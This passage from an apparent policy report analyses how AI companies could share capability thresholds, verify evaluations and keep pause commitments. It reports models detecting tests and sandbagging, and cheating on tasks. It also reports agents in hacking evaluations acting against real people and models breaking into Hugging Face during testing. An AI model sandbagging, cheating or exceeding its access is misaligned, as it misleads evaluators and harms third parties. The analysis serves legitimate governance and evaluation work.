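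Biology also has no equivalent of the cyber range. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole task, that outsiders have validated, and on which models have not already reached the top score. The nearest candidates were Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model might also have given less help if it detected that the trial was a test.

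For now, companies would have to base a biological floor on a shared procedure. They could agree to run the same trial, with the same number of participants and the same baseline. They could also agree to apply the safeguards for known weapons whenever they cannot rule out the ability, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

### Automated AI research: reconciling two speeds

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as a year that brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective scale (three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient), a year at double speed would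 bring an 81-fold increase. OpenAI's wording instead describes progress at about five times the normal speed for several months.

Anterola and colleagues reconcile OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds by calculating how much extra progress each implies. Anthropic's threshold, twelve months at double speed, gives 24 months' worth of progress, a gain of 12 months. OpenAI's, three months at five times the speed, gives 15 months' worth, also a gain of 12 months. OpenAI's threshold requires a more capable model because the gain comes in a quarter of the time. They therefore use it as the common floor, reasoning that a model that meets it will also have met Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's phrase, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit.

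To apply this floor, evaluators would compare a new model's benchmark scores with the earlier trend. Suppose the best score normally rises by 12 points a year, or 3 a quarter. The floor would require a rise of at least 15 points in a quarter. The benchmark would need several years of scores to establish the trend, and enough difficult questions left for models to gain that much.

The rule would not cover a year in which progress ran at four times the normal speed, because it never reached five times. Yet the field would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as the floor implies. A rule based on the extra progress itself, such as 12 months' worth within any period of a year or less, would cover this case. It would also match Anthropic's threshold more closely, although OpenAI would then have to act earlier than its current wording requires.

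Another difference is that a company can consider expected progress when judging whether it has met its own threshold, but a test based on benchmark scores can't include such expectations. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the company's threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go. Under the proposed floor, neither Anthropic nor the other companies would have had a duty to respond to the announcement.

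An agreement that counted expectations would give earlier warning but rely heavily on each company's judgement. Anthropic (2026) has found that judgement difficult, writing in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress level. Under a shared text, every company would need to treat that case the same way.

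### What a company must do after crossing

Even if companies agreed on thresholds, they would still have to agree on what to do when a model reaches one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level, and security controls while it develops one. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

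What a company recommends for all developers can be much stricter than what it commits to itself. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even groups backed by the most capable states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development and regular reports on risk, but does not guarantee that it will meet that standard.

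All three companies accept that their safeguards achieve less if competitors don't adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind writes that its framework would protect society only if other relevant organisations did as much. OpenAI considers how much risk its models add to the risk other developers' models already pose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

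Anthropic has gone further and made a conditional commitment covering models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their level of protection and delay its own development until it has done so. But Anthropic warns that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether this condition holds.

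## Whether rivals could trust and check the test results

Anthropic has offered to match its competitors' protections, which it can do only if it knows what they are. A shared threshold would require the same kind of knowledge. Before a company holds back a profitable model because of a test result, it will want reason to believe that its rivals ran the same test on their best models and reported what they found.

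### What a precursor test has to do

Rivals can rely on a precursor test only if it meets four conditions. A model must pass it before becoming dangerous, early enough for the developer to build safeguards. Different evaluators must get similar results from the same model, or each company will favour whichever evaluator gives the answer it wants. The test must be hard to game. Outsiders must be able to see the result and enough of the method to recognise a badly run test.

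Under a shared threshold, a company would gain from a low score, though people who worry about gaming usually think of inflated ones. The company could get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model few attempts, a small token budget or poor tools. It could also train the model less on a subject that the test relies on, while the model's general ability keeps rising.

Keeping test tasks secret makes a test harder to game but also harder to check. Developers can train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, but if the tasks are private, rivals have to trust evaluators that the tasks measure the right thing. A single evaluator could produce comparable results by holding the tasks and running them on every company's models, but every company would have to trust that evaluator.

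The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the April hacking tests, already looks for early signs of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts basic "precursor" skills, which come before the hazardous abilities, and results from simplified tests of self-replication and AI research.

### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

A shared threshold has to specify which version of a model evaluators should test, and require a new test when the developer changes the model, because scores can differ between versions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the range. A newer version of the model later completed it in six of ten attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step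 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a second range, which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

The number of steps completed was an earlier warning sign than the number of full attacks. No model completed a full attack until April, but the best model's average had already risen from 11 steps in November 2025 to 16 in February. A rule that took effect at an average of 16 steps, half the range, would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6 two months before any model completed a full attack.

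AISI warned in April that its ranges were easier than real networks. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institute could say only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

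Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

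Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent, based on the same kind of confidence interval that Anterola and colleagues use. OpenAI's models went from complete failure to success in all twelve runs, with no model in between. A developer that relied on full completions would have had no warning. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

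The models had some help because the range had no active defenders and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also tested them with their safeguards against hacking turned off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Turning them off suits a capability threshold, which should reflect what someone could do after stealing the model and removing its safeguards.

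Another evaluator, Irregular, found a less abrupt change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on one set of hacking challenges rose from 14 to 63 per cent at the easy level, from 15 to 30 per cent at the medium level and from 17 to 39 per cent at the hard level. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level. Both evaluators found a large improvement, but a company arguing that its model was still some way from being dangerous would cite Irregular's results at the highest level, while its rivals would cite Zero Energy. The companies would need to choose the test in advance. They should also check that its levels reflect difficulty for a model, since both models did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones.

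Among the tests considered here, cyber ranges come closest to meeting all four conditions. Success is easy to recognise, and an outside body runs the test and publishes the results. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other companies' models, but until it does, OpenAI's rivals have no results on this range to compare with OpenAI's.

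Running these tests has also become dangerous. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agreement that relied on a single evaluator would need a rule for pauses in testing, because companies might otherwise treat the absence of a test as permission to go ahead.

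### METR's time horizon

METR measures an AI agent's ability by how long people take to do the tasks that the agent can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

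P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

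A threshold should therefore state the success rate as well as the task length. If b were 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed about one time in ten on tasks that take a person 90 hours. That may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts, provided the successes aren't confined to a few easy tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

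The same update says that the abilities are getting harder to measure, and METR's earlier work shows several causes. Long tasks are expensive to time. METR (2026) acknowledged that, for the version of the test introduced in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Skilled people are also a less useful benchmark once models match or beat them, as Kinniment and colleagues found models usually do on coding and optimisation tasks.

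As models complete nearly all of a test's tasks, the estimates become very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, AI horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

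METR has added tasks that call for judgement, and these are harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research, but a threshold that used them would depend on the scorers' opinions.

In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but individual horizons were much less certain. If the people who set the times were all faster or all slower than typical experts by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Rivals could therefore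 agree on the trend more easily than on whether a particular model had reached a 20-hour horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Companies shouldn't assume that a given multiple always represents the same amount of progress.

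Developers could also game the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's published task descriptions show developers what to train on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. The paper's author suspects this was because there were only six, mostly hacking contests, and developers were then cautious about training models to hack. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could use the same weakness to keep its score low. METR keeps some tasks private and has people review suspicious runs, but these measures mainly help against models that cheat to get a high score.

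### How far below the danger level to set the trigger

Suppose that evaluators test a company's models every six months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

A model could score just below the trigger on one test, and its successor could score 3.2 times as high on the next. The trigger therefore has to be at least that far below the danger level. As a hypothetical example, if companies agreed that a model would become dangerous at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, they would have to act at 50 hours. Nobody has established where the danger begins.

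Safeguards also take time to build. If they take three months, the trigger has to allow for nine months of growth, which lowers it to about 28 hours. If the measured horizon could also be 2.3 times too low, the trigger falls to about 12 hours. Public models passed that point some time ago, so under these assumptions the companies would already have to act. More frequent testing would allow a higher trigger, because growth between tests would be smaller, at about 1.5-fold with a test every two months.

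The margin also depends on a growth rate that evaluators keep revising. AISI's estimate of how long AI time horizons for hacking take to double, based on horizons estimated at 80 per cent reliability, fell sharply in three months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold |
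| METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold |
| METR, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold |

Companies that had fixed a 1.7-fold margin in November 2025 would have found it too small by February. It would be safer to write the formula into the agreement and let the evaluator update the doubling time. A company might object that this would let the trigger fall without its consent. The parties could limit how far the trigger moves in one revision, but that would leave the margin too small if progress suddenly sped up.

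### OpenAI's research-task figures

OpenAI does its own measuring of how well its agents automate its research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

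If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, these figures measure that danger more directly than a benchmark does, because they show the share of a leading company's research that AI completes. They also suggest lower capability. The agents succeeded a little less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas the best public models reach 27 hours on METR's tasks at the same success rate.

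Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR's tasks, by its own account, are self-contained and have clear goals, while most real work relies on background knowledge and involves other people. Naam sees the gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In an agreement, a threshold of 27 hours on one measure might correspond to less than an hour or two on the other.

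OpenAI's figures would be hard to use across companies. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, and they will probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay level while the agents' ability rose. Another company would have different tasks and different standards for finishing them. Outsiders see only what OpenAI publishes. The Rundown AI made a similar complaint about OpenAI's earlier report, whose charts left out uncertain outcomes. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

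A shared version of the test would need a fixed sample of tasks. An outside evaluator could draw them at random from each company's records every quarter, have that company's agents attempt them, and mark the results by a common standard. It could keep some tasks from earlier quarters to check whether the work had become harder. But the evaluator would have to see each company's current research, which is what the companies most want to hide from one another.

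### When a test can't rule the ability out

A model that completes a cyber range has shown that it has the ability, but one that fails may also have it if the evaluators didn't find the right way to draw it out. For example, OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and had confirmed by 1 September that it had. Constantin reports that in December AISI found its own results supported that rating.

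Small samples explain part of the gap. If a model fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate of 5 per cent, evaluators would need 59 failures in a row. That is affordable on Zero Energy, where a typical solution cost GPT-6.2 Astra $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000. But extra runs don't help if every run uses the wrong tools or instructions.

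The rule that companies adopt for unclear results will affect how hard they test. If safeguards become compulsory only once a model has shown a dangerous ability, a company gains by testing badly. Requiring safeguards unless the company can rule the ability out gives it a reason to test well, because careless testing then leads to more safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI already followed this second rule for biological weapons. However, it means some harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need.

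Models also often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model may behave differently in the test than it would in use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

A negative test result is less reassuring if models can underperform on purpose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would detect it 90 per cent of the time. If the test doesn't find the ability, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Now suppose that half of the models with the ability would recognise the test and underperform. Detection drops to 45 per cent, and the chance after a negative result is still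 about 12 per cent. AISI's figure comes from tests of how a model behaves, so it doesn't show that models are hiding their hacking ability.

When a model passes a test by completing an attack, the result is still good evidence that it can carry out that attack. Evaluators only have to make sure that it didn't cheat. This is a reason to base the strictest duties on tests that models have passed, and to demand other evidence before accepting a failure as proof of safety.

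When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Outsiders can't get either kind of evidence from a public model alone. AISI now finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

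OpenAI has responded to the problem by looking beyond tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), it monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. A model's behaviour over months of real work is harder to fake than in a test, but rivals would need somebody inside the company to tell them about it.

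### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the most direct form of checking in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's models. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could run its tests.

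The exercise showed that competitors could give each other access and publish unflattering results. It also showed how much a result can depend on what the tester counts. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models would therefore look better if the tester counted errors, though OpenAI's might look better if it counted useful answers.

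The exercise had serious limits as a way to verify a threshold. The companies mostly examined how models behaved, and they set no level of ability at which either would have to act. Each used its own tests, so the results weren't directly comparable. They also tested only models that were already public. A rival can run many tests on a public model without permission, though usually with the model's safeguards in place. It can't do this before release, when a threshold would do the most good.

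### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

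| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. The two companies' different terms could matter in a crisis. A delay of a few weeks is minor for a general risk report, but it could make a warning that a model has crossed a threshold come too late. A shared agreement could allow delays for detailed evidence but require evaluators to report a crossing immediately.

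Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

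Anthropic's reason is fair, and it points to a problem for any agreement between rivals. The best evidence about automated research is information about how a company does its research. If Anthropic published this information, competitors could check its claims but also copy its methods, which might speed up the progress that a threshold is meant to control.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. This gives rivals more to go on than the company's word, though they still can't see all the evidence. They could agree to accept a short statement from the evaluator on whether a model had crossed the threshold, how confident the evaluator was, and whether it had seen everything it asked for. The outside auditors that the Accord requires could report in the same form.

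Rivals could still dispute a verdict when the estimate is close to the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as a doubling in the rate of progress, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a doubling, so even six people with employee-like access couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic was above it, though they could say that it was below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's threshold. Rivals would have fewer disputes if they chose thresholds unlikely to fall within the evaluator's margin of error, or agreed to act once the top of the estimated range reached the threshold.

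METR is the only organisation with embedded staff under both announcements, so it is the closest thing to a common auditor. It could apply one standard at both companies, although confidentiality duties may stop it from telling either company what it saw at the other. METR is also not fully independent. It acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and the tokens to run them, and an evaluator that depends on the companies for access may hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

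### Unreleased models and training runs

METR publishes its regular time-horizon estimates only once a model is public. In mid-2026 it still had none for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release.

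AISI tests some models before release. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. AISI published its results on 1 December, so OpenAI's competitors learned how the model had done on Zero Energy only after it was on sale. If a shared threshold had applied, competitors would have had no independent confirmation of the result when OpenAI decided to launch.

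A model can also be dangerous before it is released. Its developer may use it to automate research, someone may steal it, or it may cause harm during testing. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Checks timed to a product launch would come too late for any of these dangers.

Training runs are harder still to observe. Outsiders don't know when a company has started one, how much computing power it is using, or how capable the partly trained model has become. Companies could agree to tell the evaluator about every run above a certain size before it begins, and to allow tests at fixed points during training. The evaluator would also need access to records of how each company uses its computing power, to check for runs the company didn't declare.

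## Whether a promise to stop survives competition

Even if a trusted evaluator finds that two rivals' models have both crossed a shared threshold, each company still has to decide whether to keep its promise to stop until it has the required safeguards. The better choice may depend on what it expects the other company to do.

### Two companies that cross the same threshold

Suppose that each company's payoff depends on both decisions, and that higher numbers are better.

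| | Rival holds | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Both companies do better if they both hold than if they both continue. A company that holds alone gets nothing, because it loses customers and falls behind its rival. The table gives two possible values for continuing alone, and each produces a different game.

If continuing alone is worth 4, a company does better by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, when each could have had 3 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop doesn't change it unless breaking the promise lowers the company's payoff.

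If continuing alone is worth only 2, each company wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game. If q is the probability that the rival holds, holding is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q. Holding is therefore better when

3q > 1 + q, or q > 1/2

With two companies, each will keep its promise to stop once it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. This is harder with the six companies that signed the Accord. If one company that continues can spoil the outcome for the rest, each needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that all five others will stop. If those five decide independently, each has to be about 87 per cent likely to stop.

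A penalty can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If a company that breaks its promise loses L, and the others detect this with probability p, continuing costs it an extra p × L on average. Holding is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

p × L > 1

The penalty has to be more than 2 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and more than 10 if the chance is 10 per cent. Even a penalty too small to solve the prisoner's dilemma helps in the assurance game. If the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is 0.5, each company needs to think the other is at least 25 per cent likely to keep its promise.

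Rivals that face the same choice with every new model can also punish each other for breaking the agreement. Suppose each holds until it sees the other continue, and from then on always continues. Breaking the agreement earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while keeping it earns 3 every time. A company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat of punishment won't deter a company that thinks winning the current round would decide the whole race, as it might with automated AI research.

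### Which game the companies are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That is true of both games. Telling them apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped, and no frontier developer has yet been in that position.

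*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, which is q in the model. The other four correspond to the payoffs: large gains from mutual cooperation, small losses from cooperating alone, small gains from exploiting a rival's cooperation, and large losses when nobody cooperates. An agreement can therefore encourage cooperation by changing any of the five numbers, including ones unrelated to punishment.

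A company's beliefs about danger also affect which game it thinks it is in. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong and minus 4 if there is a catastrophe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent expects 3.92 from continuing alone and so faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 25 per cent expects 2 and faces an assurance game. The game changes at 12.5 per cent. The 1 and 25 per cent figures are the sceptical and concerned forecasters' estimates after a positive test result, so people who accept the same result may still disagree about whether to keep a promise based on it.

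One sceptical company is enough to stop the others from keeping a promise to stop, because they know it will continue. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa makes roughly this argument in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He sees "zero chance" of a slowdown and expects Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, to refuse.

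Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called pacing "in everyone's interest". These statements are weak evidence that the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down if the others do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it would keep its promise, because it gains most when they keep theirs and it breaks its own.

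Companies' actions are better evidence. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. It had no agreement that its competitors would pause too. Pausing alone briefly is evidently not as ruinous as the zero in the table. But the pause came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had its own reasons to stop.

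For short pauses over dangers that would hurt the developer, the evidence fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, and may even fit a game in which companies keep their promise to stop, regardless of what their rivals do. Automated AI research is different because the leader could use its model to extend its lead, which makes continuing alone more valuable. Nobody has tested a promise to stop in that situation. It would be safer to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma, with real penalties, even if they turn out to be unnecessary.

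Better information about rivals could also make competition more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can improve their chances of building advanced AI first by neglecting safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing one another's capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety might put it ahead. This suggests that an evaluator should tell rivals whether an AI model has crossed the threshold and whether its developer is keeping its promise to stop, but keep detailed scores private where it can. The paper doesn't show that verification is harmful, because its teams had no agreement to enforce.

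### Clauses that let a company out

Safety frameworks have long allowed for rivals that don't cooperate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

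In principle, a clause like this can strengthen an agreement. If a company is certain that its rival will match whatever it does, it can no longer get the payoff of 4 for continuing alone. It can only hold and get 3 or continue and get 1, so holding is the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI's clause is too loose to have much of this effect. OpenAI only "may" respond, so a rival can't be certain that it will. The clause also applies when a rival releases a system, which the rival may already have been using internally for months. The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as more companies drop their safeguards. The first unprotected model may add a lot of risk, but the second adds less if attackers can already use the first. Each company could honestly conclude that its own adjustment made little difference. The requirement to remain more protective limits the damage,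 though if it means more protective than the rival, OpenAI would only have to be more careful than the least careful developer.

Google DeepMind doesn't promise a particular response in its framework. It acknowledges the problem of stopping alone by saying that the framework protects society only if other organisations do as much, but a rival can't tell from this whether Google DeepMind would stop or continue.

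The clause allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions became broader. GovAI notes that the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any frontier developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

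### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to stop. It argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

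Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, particularly for biological weapons, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had come to favour competitiveness, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety. Third, Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a US research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

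Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that protecting models against state-backed attackers on the timescale Anthropic expected would mean pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting its models so severely that the effect was similar. He doesn't think Anthropic should do this alone. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, he expects outsiders would see a pause as crying wolf. He also doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right that other developers wouldn't stop even if Anthropic agreed to stop in return, both games in the table are too optimistic, because they assume that everyone prefers stopping together to racing.

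The old promise also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. GovAI explains that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive response, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a good argument against letting a company judge itself, but a weaker one against the promise, because an outside judge would remove much of the incentive.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments. But he argues that people had relied on them, and that breaking them makes later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He also sees a large difference between the old clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first without equivalent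 protection, and the new policy, under which Anthropic is willing to cross first.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that his earlier writing on if-then commitments always aimed at regulation and generally discussed escape clauses.

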